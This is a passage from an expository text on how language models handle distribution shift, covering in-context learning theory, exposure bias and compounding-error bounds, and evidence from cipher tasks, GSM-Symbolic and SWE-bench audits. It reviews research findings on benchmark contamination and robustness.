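A model can also handle a new task through in-context learning, where the effect of a shift depends on which part of the prompt changes. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) study prompts that list pairs of inputs and outputs from an unknown linear function, followed by a new input, the query. Their model is a transformer with a single layer of linear attention. Attention combines information from different positions in the context, and linear attention omits the softmax that ordinary transformers include. This simplification lets the researchers prove that training finds the best possible parameters and work out exactly what the trained model computes.

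With one input variable, the function is y = wx, and the slope w differs from prompt to prompt. The least-squares estimate of w is the prompt's average of xy divided by its average of x². The trained transformer also computes the average of xy, but it divides by a constant in its weights, which for long training prompts is close to the variance of the training inputs. If the inputs in a new prompt have that variance, the two methods agree once the prompt is long enough.

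This explains what the model can tolerate. If the slope is unlike any in training, the average of xy still leads to the right answer. If the outputs are noisy or the true function is curved, the model comes close to the best linear fit. Zhang and colleagues call these task shifts. A query shift, where only the final input comes from a different distribution, also does no harm if the prompt is long, because the estimate of w does not depend on the query.

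But if all the inputs in the prompt are c times as large as in training, the average of xy is c² times as large. The constant has not changed, so the answer is c² times too large. At 100 times the training variance, the same shift as in the regression example, c is 10 and every answer is 100 times the correct one, whereas least squares would be exactly right. Zhang and colleagues use the term covariate shift only for this last case, although in all three cases the context as a whole comes from a different distribution than in training.

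Training on prompts with many different variances doesn't solve the problem for linear attention, because the model divides by the same constant for every prompt. If the variance follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the best constant gives answers that average one third of the correct value, even on new prompts from the same mixture.

Larger transformers adapt better to changes in the inputs. Zhang and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on functions of 20 variables. A model trained with a fixed variance for every input handled moderate differences in variance but failed when the variances were four or nine times larger. Training on varied inputs helped, though the model was still less accurate than least squares at the factor of nine. Errors also rose sharply when prompts were longer than any in training. Zhang and colleagues suspect the positional encodings,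 the parameters that mark each position in the context, because training never adjusts the encodings for positions beyond the longest training prompt. Those encodings have no effect on the training loss, which is the case that Ge and colleagues have to exclude.

Later work mostly supports the distinction between shifts in the inputs and shifts in the task:

- In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025), transformers did well on prompts like those in training but failed when the inputs covered a wider range, although the function was the same and classical estimators remained exact.
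- *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (2025) reports notably worse performance when the inputs are skewed, and also when the outputs are noisy.
- *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) traces the problem to the same mechanism, attention weights that fit the variances and correlations of the training inputs.
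- *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) proves that a transformer can learn in context and remain robust when the mix of tasks changes.

Transformers' ability to handle new tasks also has limits. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) cites earlier work in which transformers failed on linear functions whose weights were orthogonal to all those in training, and so pointed in entirely new directions. The training tasks in Zhang and colleagues' analysis, by contrast, covered every direction. In the 2025 paper's own experiments, transformers moved from a specialised solution to a general-purpose one as the training tasks became more diverse.

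All of these studies use small models trained on synthetic regressions, so they provide little evidence of how often a commercial chatbot fails in this way. They do establish that a model can learn a procedure that is almost perfect on D but differs from the general method it resembles.

### Whether a model of all text can be well-specified

A language model is almost certainly not well-specified in the strict sense, though Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are large and expressive enough to be "approximately" well-specified. The small GPT-2 model, for example, summarises each context in 768 numbers, from which it has to produce probabilities for about 50,000 tokens. Saunshi and colleagues prove that, for given word vectors, the best such model is guaranteed to match only 768 weighted sums of the true probabilities in each context, not the probabilities themselves.

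An approximate match may be enough, but only if it is close in the contexts that deployment favours. A low training loss shows that it is close on average over D. With long prompts, the linear-attention transformer has almost no error on its training distribution, so by that standard it is approximately well-specified, yet its answers can be 100 times too large elsewhere. The straight line through y = x² would also look nearly perfect if only one training input in a million were 3. (A small misfit can also matter more over a long answer than over one token.)

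Making the class larger does not solve this. The predictor that Izzo describes, which looks up how often each token followed each context, belongs to a class that contains every possible p*, so it is perfectly well-specified. Suppose for simplicity that only two tokens can follow each context. The class then has one parameter per context, and the formula of Ge and colleagues gives

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) = sum of Q(x)/D(x) over all contexts x

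The sum again contains a density ratio for every context, and a single context outside the support of D makes it infinite. Maximum likelihood is still optimal for this class, but the optimum is very poor. The regression had a good result because all inputs share the slope, not just because the model was well-specified.

How far the favourable theory applies to text therefore depends on how much different contexts have in common. Grammar, arithmetic and translation follow rules that cover both common and rare inputs, and a model class might well contain something close to the right rule. Arbitrary facts are more like separate entries in a table, so even if the model class contains the truth, learning a million people's birthdays does not help a model predict another person's.

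## When the model reads its own output

Even if the prompts people type into a chatbot were random draws from the training distribution, D, the contexts would shift once the model started to write. Under teacher forcing, every prediction in training follows real text, but in use the tenth token of an answer follows nine tokens that the model produced. If one of those nine is a mistake, the context may be one that rarely occurs in real text. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, because training never exposes the model to its own mistakes.

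The model causes this covariate shift itself. A perfect predictor would write text with the same frequencies as the source, so its own output would cause no shift. An imperfect predictor does cause a shift, and theorists have proved that the resulting error can grow with the square of the answer's length, in proportion to the length, or not at all, depending on their assumptions.

### How errors compound

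Much of the theory comes from imitation learning, in which a program (the learner) learns a skill, such as steering a car, from recordings of an expert. In behaviour cloning, the simplest method, the learner fits a model that predicts the expert's action in each recorded situation. Next-token training is behaviour cloning with writers as the experts, contexts as the situations and tokens as the actions. A good driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the recordings rarely show how to get back from the edge.

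Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published the classic bound in 2010. A short version of the argument comes from Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. Suppose that each context has only one right next token. Let e be the model's chance of getting a token wrong when all the text before it is right, averaged over the H positions in the answer. As with chains of reasoning steps, the chance that the first mistake occurs at a given position is at most the error rate at that position on real text. Adding up the positions gives

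chance of any mistake ≤ H × e

With e = 0.001 and H = 100, the chance is at most 0.1.

Now suppose that everything after the first mistake is lost, as when a car leaves the road. A mistake at position t then costs H − t + 1 tokens, which is never more than H, so

expected number of lost tokens ≤ H × (H × e) = H²e

In the example, the bound is 10 tokens out of 100. If the error rate is the same at every position, the expected loss is only about 5 tokens, because the first mistake comes halfway through on average. The expected loss reaches 10 if all the errors fall on the first token, because the model then gets that token wrong a tenth of the time and loses the whole answer each time. Doubling the length to 200 raises the bound to 40. If mistakes didn't affect later tokens, the model would get only 0.1 tokens wrong on average in 100, and 0.2 in 200.

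The bound on expected loss grows with the square of H only when every token is scored separately. If people judge each answer as a whole, the loss is at most one per answer, however many mistakes it contains, so the expected loss is at most H × e.

Ross and Bagnell showed that their bound is tight with an example in which a particular learner errs at a given rate. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that a learner trained by behaviour cloning would make no mistakes on that example after a single demonstration. The example proves that the bound cannot be improved, but not that training produces such a learner. Rajaraman and colleagues therefore built harder problems, on which every learner's expected loss is at least proportional to SH²/N, where S is the number of possible situations and N the number of demonstrations. The learner has no information about situations missing from the demonstrations,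 and wrong guesses there are penalised as heavily as possible.

### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger, a method that adds situations the learner itself reaches to the training data. The learner first trains on recordings of an expert and then acts on its own. The expert labels each situation the learner reached with the right action. The learner trains again with these examples included, and the cycle repeats. In the paper's experiments, learners trained this way steered a car in a racing game and played Super Mario Bros. better than learners trained with earlier methods.

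The benefit follows from a comparison between runs in which the learner controls the first t steps and the expert controls the rest. Giving the learner one more step changes the result only if the learner errs at that step. Let μ be the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Going from a run under the expert's control to one under the learner's takes H such changes, so

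expected loss ≤ μ × H × e

where e is now the error rate in situations that the learner itself reaches. As *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) explains, DAgger replaces H² with μH. If an expert could recover from any mistake within five steps, μ would be 5, and the limit in the example would be 0.5 lost tokens instead of 10.

If no one can recover, as when the car goes over a cliff, μ can be as large as H and the advantage disappears. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that their lower limit holds even for learners that can question the expert, so DAgger can't beat behaviour cloning in the worst case. For a language model, the method would also be expensive, because a person would have to say how each faulty draft should continue. But the answers would define a right continuation for contexts outside the support of D, where p* is undefined. (Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own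 output, with rewards in place of corrections.)

### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, drew a much stronger conclusion in a slide deck of March 2023, which includes a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (A model is autoregressive if each token it produces becomes part of the next context.) Suppose that every token has a chance e of taking the answer away from all correct answers, and that nothing can bring it back. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

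(1 − e)^n

In Bachmann and Nagarajan's example, a model with a 1 per cent error rate per token has only about a 13 per cent chance of producing a correct 200-token answer.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) states the premises: the accuracy of each step is constant and independent of the other steps, and the model never corrects itself. It also points out that the same formula can be encouraging, because a gain in accuracy that looks trivial on short tasks makes much longer tasks feasible. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps without error. At 99.9 per cent, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, about ten times as many.

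The independence assumption matters a great deal when n × e is large. An average error rate of 1 per cent over 200 tokens is compatible with any success rate from 0 to 99 per cent. If every answer contains two tokens that the model always gets wrong, no answer is right. If the model gets every token wrong on 1 per cent of questions and none wrong on the rest, 99 per cent of answers are right. When n × e is small, independence makes little difference to the lower limit. For 100 tokens and an error rate of 0.001, the formula gives a success rate of 90.5 per cent, and the bound that doesn't assume independence guarantees at least 90 per cent.

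The weakest premise is that an answer can't recover from a mistake. A model can write "that can't be right" and start again, and Bachmann and Nagarajan note that other software can check each step and backtrack. Suppose that at each token, a model on the right track has a 1 per cent chance of leaving it, and a model off the track has a 10 per cent chance of returning. The proportion of tokens off the track then levels off at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.1), or about 9 per cent, however long the answer is. Ordinary prose also has many acceptable continuations, so a token that differs from a reference answer is often not a mistake.

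Whether e is constant is an empirical question, and it can rise or fall. LeCun's arithmetic is right if his premises hold, but a model can be autoregressive without meeting them.

### What the chain rule guarantees

The average-case guarantee does extend to text the model generates. The chain rule holds for answers as it does for whole documents, because the logarithm of a product of token probabilities is a sum with one term per token:

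KL divergence between whole answers = sum of the average KL divergences at each position = H × ε

where ε is the excess loss per token of the answer. All the contexts on the right-hand side are real text. But the left-hand side compares the distribution of real answers with the distribution of answers that the model generates, including the ones that begin with a mistake. A loss that training measures only on real text therefore limits how far generated text can depart from it, provided that the prompts come from D.

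By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between the distributions of real and generated answers is at most √(Hε/2), where H is the number of tokens and ε is the excess loss per token. With an excess loss of 0.0002 nats per token, the limit for a 100-token answer is 0.1, so if 5 per cent of real answers contain a contradiction, at most 15 per cent of generated ones do. Quadrupling the length doubles the limit. At 0.02 nats per token, the limit for 100 tokens is 1, the largest possible distance, so it guarantees nothing about the generated answers.

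The result is stronger if there is only one right answer. By Jensen's inequality, the average chance that the model produces it is at least exp(−Hε). With an excess loss ε of 0.01 nats per token and a length H of 200 tokens, that is at least 13.5 per cent. LeCun's formula gives nearly the same figure, so in this case it gives about the lowest success rate that the excess loss allows, and the true rate may be much higher.

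This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell. The chain rule limits the chance of a mistake. If one mistake can ruin H tokens, the expected loss can still be H times that chance, but exposure bias adds no further loss.

### A guarantee that does not depend on length

These bounds treat ε as a fixed error per token, so the total error they allow grows with the length of the answer. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) instead analyzes the total error after training on n complete answers, and finds that it need not grow with length.

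Their theorem uses the squared Hellinger distance. Each possible answer contributes the squared difference between the square root of its true probability and the square root of the model's probability for it. The sum over all answers is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no answer in common. If there is one right answer and the model gives it a probability of 0.98, the squared distance is 0.0201, close to the 0.02 chance of error. The Hellinger distance itself, the square root of this sum, is at least as large as the total variation distance.

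Suppose that training chooses the model with the lowest log loss from a class of M models, one of which equals p*. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

squared Hellinger distance ≤ 2 ln(M/δ)/n

With a million models, 10,000 examples and 99 per cent confidence, the limit is 0.0037. The frequency of any property then differs by at most 6 percentage points between real and generated answers. If each context has only one right next token, a further theorem limits the rate of wrong answers to 8 ln(2M/δ)/n, which is 1.5 per cent here. Neither formula includes the length H, so the limits are the same for 100 tokens as for 100,000.

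A long answer gives more evidence against a bad model than a short one does. A model that errs slightly on every token assigns long training answers a much lower probability than p* does, so training rules it out. The errors that remain after training are concentrated in a small proportion of answers. When there is only one right answer, moving from real contexts to generated ones also doesn't change the chance that the model departs from that answer at some point, because the real and generated contexts are identical until the first error.

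The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The class contains p*, so it is well-specified.
- The class does not have to grow with the length of the answers. Transformers use the same weights at every position, which helps, but a longer task may still require a richer class.
- The examples are independent, and prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in training.
- People judge the answer as a whole. If every token counts separately, the limit on the loss is H times as large.

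This result is consistent with the quadratic lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues because their learner needs a separate rule for every step, which makes ln M grow in proportion to H. Foster and colleagues prove that if all steps share one rule, no learner, even one that can question the expert, can improve on log loss for every class of models. They still expect interaction to help in practice, for reasons the theory does not yet capture.

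If several continuations are acceptable, the worst-case bound on the loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. If an error at any token counts, n must then grow with the square of the output's length.

The simple formula gives no useful limit for a real language model. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion weights and was trained on about 146 million passages. If each weight takes up 16 bits, the class contains 2 to the power of 192 billion models, and the limit on the squared distance is about 1,800, although the distance can never exceed 2. Finer measures of complexity than counting models would give lower limits, but nobody has derived a useful one for a model of this size.

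### How misspecification brings length back

A model of all human text is almost certainly misspecified. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, prove that the error can then grow with answer length again. Let m be the squared Hellinger distance between p* and the closest model in the class. In some of their examples, next-token training produces a model whose squared distance from p* is of the order of H × m for answers of H tokens, up to a constant maximum. If m is 0.0001 and answers have 1,000 tokens, that squared distance can be of the order of 0.1.

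Minimizing log loss can select the worse model. Suppose, for example, the class contains only two models and each context has one correct next token.

- Model A is perfect except on a subject that makes up 0.01 per cent of documents, where its loss is 5 nats per token. Its average excess loss is 0.0005 nats.
- Model B has an excess loss of 0.0004 nats on every token of every document.

Next-token training favours model B at any document length because log loss gives a great deal of weight to extreme errors on rare inputs. B's typical answers are worse, though. It makes a mistake in about 4 per cent of 100-token documents and 33 per cent of 1,000-token documents, while model A makes mistakes in about 0.01 per cent of documents of any length. But B is much better for someone who asks about the rare subject, because A is almost certain to fail on it.

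Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that, apart from terms that shrink as the data grow, the squared distance is at most of the order of H × m × ln W/δ. Here δ is the permitted chance of failure, and W is the largest factor by which the true probability of a next token can exceed a model's. If W is unbounded, the trained model can be arbitrarily bad, because an otherwise excellent model has infinite loss if it gives a single token zero probability.

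They then ask whether a better objective could avoid the factor of H. For any method that adds up a separate loss for each token, they construct a source and a class for which the squared distance is at least of the order of H × m, even with unlimited data. No next-token objective can therefore avoid the growth in every case, but the theorem doesn't show that the growth must cause noticeable harm. The proof uses classes with a separate model for every position, unlike transformers, and m is 2^(−H) in the construction. For 100 tokens, m is less than one in 10²⁹, and 100 times that is still negligible.

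The ρ-estimator avoids the factor. It compares models by the probabilities they give to whole answers, and it limits how much any one answer can count against a model. Its squared distance is at most a constant times m, plus a term that shrinks with more data. But it has to compare each model with every other model in the class, which is impractical for large models. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can match this guarantee for one simple class of models.

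The measure of misfit also matters. Foster and colleagues prove that log loss has a guarantee that does not depend on length, even under misspecification, if some model in the class has a small chi-square divergence from the true distribution over whole answers. This condition is much stricter, and Model A would fail it badly because chi-square divergence heavily penalises a model that gives a real document almost no probability.

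### Experiments on length

Foster and colleagues tested their theory on a simple artificial language, in which a string is valid if every bracket closes in the right order. They trained a small transformer to complete such strings and used it as the expert. They then trained a second transformer with the same architecture on the expert's output, so the model class contained the true distribution. With the number of training examples fixed, the second model fell further behind the expert as the required completions became longer.

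Their explanation is that longer strings require a more complex expert, so the class has to grow. The expert's weights did grow with length, which supports this, but weight size is only an indirect measure of complexity. In two control tasks, a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, length does not make the skill harder, and the gap between learner and expert did not widen between 50 and 500 steps. The theory therefore predicted the results well where its assumptions clearly held, but in the only test on anything like language, performance still worsened with length.

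Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline was not just old errors carried forward.

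To find out why accuracy fell over many turns, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen proportion of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history had no errors, so a long context does some harm by itself. It fell further as the proportion of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but errors in the history still reduced their accuracy.

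Even a perfect predictor can self-condition. Suppose that 95 per cent of writers make a mistake in 1 per cent of their lines, and the other 5 per cent make one in 30 per cent. Before seeing any of a text, a perfect predictor assigns a probability of about 2.5 per cent to a mistake in the first line. If that line contains a mistake, the writer is more likely than not to be a careless one, and the probability of a mistake in the second line rises to 19 per cent. A model that imitates text faithfully should therefore make more mistakes after a mistake. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that the models self-condition because they output the most likely continuation of a context full of errors. The chain rule allows this, because it limits how often generated text differs from real text, but not how a particular answer continues after going wrong.

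The effect disappeared in the Qwen3 "thinking" models, which developers trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may make a model pursue success at the task rather than the most likely continuation, or the model may work out each turn afresh because the reasoning from earlier turns is no longer in the context. In other models, removing old turns from the context reduced the problem, but asking the model to check its earlier answers did not fully solve it.

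They also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5, released in 2025, managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best. Under LeCun's premises, 2,176 steps at that success rate would require an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 per step. An error rate that low is possible, so autoregressive generation does not rule out long correct answers.

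Adding numbers from a dictionary is unlike most real work. Sinha and colleagues also read published records of failed attempts at more realistic tasks. They judged that 20 to 48 per cent of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning, though they admit that such judgements are subjective.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) studied a related question with Qwen3-8B, a small model, with its thinking mode off. In each of 400 steps, the model had to process a record and write down how many it had seen so far. Its own answers stayed in its context. It never got the count wrong in 20 runs, or 8,000 steps. But it became worse at noticing repeated records, partly because the later repeats were further from the originals. Its error rate on that part of the task rose from 0.0019 per step in the first half to 0.011 in the second.

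Serval then altered the history once in each run by adding 10 to a count that the model had written. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number without correcting it. When every later message included a reminder of the true count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. The first result supports LeCun's premise that models do not recover from errors, though only for one small model on one task. The second shows how easily outside information can restore the right answer. The experiment does not replicate self-conditioning, because adding 1 to a wrong count would be a correct step by Sinha and colleagues' measure.

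### When teacher forcing fails without any shift

These results all describe an accurate next-token predictor that starts to read its own output. But on Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task, teacher forcing does not produce an accurate predictor in the first place.

The prompt describes a network in which several separate paths lead away from a starting point, and one of them ends at a given goal. The model must write out the path from start to goal, point by point. The only hard decision is which path to take at the start. Tracing the path backwards from the goal makes this decision easy, since only one path leads there.

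Teacher forcing keeps the model from finding this solution. To predict the third point of the path, the model receives the first two, and only one connection in the prompt leads onwards from the second, so the model can look it up without considering the goal. The same shortcut works for every later point. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer. Once the model has learned the shortcut, only the first step away from the start still requires planning, and the model fails to learn to plan from that one token alone.

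Suppose there are five paths and the model has to write ten points. If it guesses the first step at random and predicts the rest correctly, its loss is ln 5, or 1.61 nats, on the first token and zero on the others. Its average loss is only 0.16 nats per token, but 80 per cent of its answers are wrong. These answers are already wrong at the first step, so the failure does not come from errors compounding. Software that checks the answer and backtracks would not help much, because the model gives all five paths the same probability.

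A transformer and Mamba, which has a different architecture, both failed on this task. Their loss on real text remains too high at the one token that matters, so the assumption of a small excess loss fails there. This differs from exposure bias, in which the loss on real text is low and errors begin during generation. In some settings, Bachmann and Nagarajan overcame the failure by training the model to predict several future tokens at once, without showing it the earlier part of the answer.

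## What tests of trained models show

The bounds permit large errors on contexts that are rare in training, but only experiments can show whether trained models make them. Most experiments compare a model's accuracy on familiar and less familiar questions, and rarity is only one possible reason for a difference. Suppose a model scores 90 per cent on a well-known test and 75 per cent on a new version. If the training text contained answers to the old test, the model might score only 84 per cent on fresh questions of the old kind. If the new version also has longer sums, those might lower the score by another 5 points, even if long sums were common in training. Rarity would then account for only the remaining 4 of the 15 points.

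Longer sums count as a covariate shift too, because the average error rises whenever inputs with a higher error become more common. But the argument's third premise is about contexts that are rare under D. Testing it requires equally hard questions that differ only in how often they occur.

### Common and rare versions of one task

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is a popular way to hide spoilers online, and *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports that it is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12. The decoding procedure is the same for both. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the shift was 12.

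McCoy and colleagues predicted errors like this from the training objective. They expected a model to do better when the task, the right answer or the input is common in text, even if a fixed rule determines the answer. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks and found all three effects, though the input mattered less than the answer. Some of GPT-4's results were:

| Task | What varies | Accuracy, likelier version | Accuracy, less likely version |
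|---|---|---|---|
| Translating into Pig Latin | The variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Decoding a cipher | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding with a shift of 13 | The input | 21% | 11% |

The answer probably has this effect because GPT-4 cannot reliably determine some letters or words and fills the gaps with likely text. Such guesses are often right when the answer is an ordinary sentence and usually wrong when it isn't. The sentence about the apocalypse fits this explanation because it is fluent English.

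This is the cleanest evidence that rarity itself causes errors, because the rule is equally simple in the common and rare cases. The control is weaker for the unlikely sentences than for the cipher shifts and the Pig Latin variants, since people would probably also make more mistakes when copying scrambled words. GPT-4 may have memorized the shift-13 forms of common words, but that would be an effect of frequency, which is what the test measures. The main limitation is that McCoy and colleagues deliberately picked tasks they expected the models to fail, so the results are a poor guide to error rates in ordinary use.

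OpenAI's o1, an early model with special training for reasoning, did substantially better than the older GPT-4 on many of the same tests. But *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), a follow-up by the same group, found that o1 had the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses. The model could have improved because it learned a more general method or because it had more practice with puzzles of this kind.

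*Strategy-Induct* (2026) gives some evidence that the accuracy gap between common and uncommon cipher shifts can shrink without new training. Its automatically generated task instructions improved accuracy more on uncommon shifts, possibly because they explain how to wrap around from the end of the alphabet to the beginning. The model's weights stayed the same, so it could already do part of the rare task, and the instructions brought that ability out. The gains were uneven across models. With a shift of 10, Llama 3.1 405B improved noticeably and GPT-4o got worse. The tests included reasoning models such as o3-mini, but the size of the gap in the strongest models of 2026 is an open question.

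Memorised answers help little on ciphers, because anyone can generate new ones. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) therefore builds a test from ciphers with shifts of 3, 6, 9 and 12, using both English words and nonsense as the hidden text. But a developer can just as easily generate millions of ciphers for training. If a future model decodes every shift equally well, we won't be able to tell from the score alone whether it generalised from the common shifts or was trained on all of them.

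### Renumbered and reworded problems

GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school maths problems, became a standard test. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates and produced 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with an irrelevant remark. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and the irrelevant remark is that "five of them were a bit smaller than average". Some models subtracted those five from the total.

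The table gives the percentage of correct answers for 5 of the 25 models.

| Model | Original | Renumbered | Two conditions added | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. They also suggested that some of the models had been trained on the original problems. The first claim is much stronger than the renumbering results justify.

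*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post by Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov, gives two reasons for caution about the drop in scores on renumbered problems. The first is that a score based on 100 questions is imprecise. Phi-3.5-mini scored 88 per cent on the original questions, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 80 to 93, which includes its score on the renumbered problems. The second is that the new problems may be harder. In the template that Mirzadeh and colleagues printed as an example, the original total was 62 toys, but the new totals run from 100 to 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimate that the larger numbers in this template would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score by 4.5 points through arithmetic mistakes alone, close to its overall drop of 5.9. For Llama 3 8B, the estimate is under 1 point. Mirzadeh and colleagues prefer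 a different significance test, but they accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the renumbering test on 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that allows for some problems being harder than others. Only 8 showed a significant change. The new problems contained larger numbers on the whole, and once the analysis allowed for this, the change was no longer significant for 4 of the 8. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except that the models were repeating patterns from their training data.

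This weakens the original claim a great deal, but a drop that isn't statistically significant can still be real, and with only 100 original questions, a drop of a few points is easy to miss. Adjusting for larger numbers also doesn't cleanly separate difficulty from rarity. Długosz and colleagues point out that large numbers take more digits to process and also occur less often in training text, so the adjustment may remove some of the effect of rarity too. All their models have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none is recent.

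Across the 25 models, the correlation between accuracy on the original problems and accuracy on the renumbered ones is above 0.97 (some base models share figures with their fine-tuned versions, so there are fewer than 25 independent results). The model with the better score on the originals was nearly always better on the renumbered problems too, though a low average error does not guarantee this. Adding an irrelevant remark to the problems weakens this pattern. Gemma 2 27B and o1-mini were one point apart on the originals and 36 points apart on problems with a remark.

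The columns also show that the gap can nearly close. With two extra conditions, accuracy fell by 29 points for Gemma 2 27B but only 2 for o1-preview. OpenAI doesn't publish o1-preview's training data, so outsiders can't tell whether it was trained on problems with extra conditions. In one small experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one added condition. It improved slightly on such problems but got worse on problems with two.

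### Are the remarks really irrelevant?

The large drops on problems with an irrelevant remark are much harder to attribute to chance. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tests whether flaws in the problems caused them. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released this part of their data, so the post used new remarks that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for 945 problems with changed numbers. On the full set, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped by amounts close to those in the original paper.

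Another model, GPT-5.5, then screened out problems whose added remark could reasonably affect the answer, such as one saying that three of a player's baskets were later "confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers". On the only 117 problems left, the drops were between 0 and 2 points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. The same holds for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the better result comes from the choice of problems and not from newer training.

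Caution is warranted because a test of 117 problems could fail to detect a small drop. The choice of judge also changed which remarks were kept. GPT-5.5 kept 12 per cent and Opus, the second judge, kept 36 per cent, although the drops were indistinguishable from zero with either selection. A more serious concern is that a language model chose which remarks counted as irrelevant, and it may have kept the ones that language models can easily ignore. It is also hard to call the kiwi problem ambiguous, since small kiwis still count as kiwis.

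The post argues that models reasonably treat a remark as relevant because people seldom mention irrelevant facts. Most maths problems in the training text probably use nearly every number they give, so a good predictor of that text might subtract the five kiwis. If so, the error arises partly because the likely continuation differs from the answer the examiner wants, and better coverage of rare inputs would not fully remove it.

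### Leaked answers and faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified is the clearest case of both problems in one test. It contains 500 real faults from open-source Python projects. A model writes a repair, and hidden tests check whether it works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4 per cent of them had serious flaws in the tests or the description. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the problem description.

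About 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole test, were flawed. If nobody could solve them without luck or inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so the models' apparent limit was largely due to flaws in the test.

Some models did have prior information about the problems. When OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the software's release notes.

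Here the two flaws partly cancel, since faulty tests lower a score and leaked answers raise it. But when an old test is compared with a new one, leaked answers raise the old score and faulty questions lower the new one, so both make the effect of a shift look larger than it is. Both flaws may well affect the comparison in GSM-Symbolic, because GSM8K had been public for years and the new remarks may have been ambiguous.

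Replacing the test helps only for a while. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead because it had found fewer and milder leaks there. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, the best models' scores on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent within eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that test for flaws too. The tasks come from the public history of software projects, so better programming, practice on similar tasks and leaked answers could all have contributed to the rise.

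### Small models with a known training distribution

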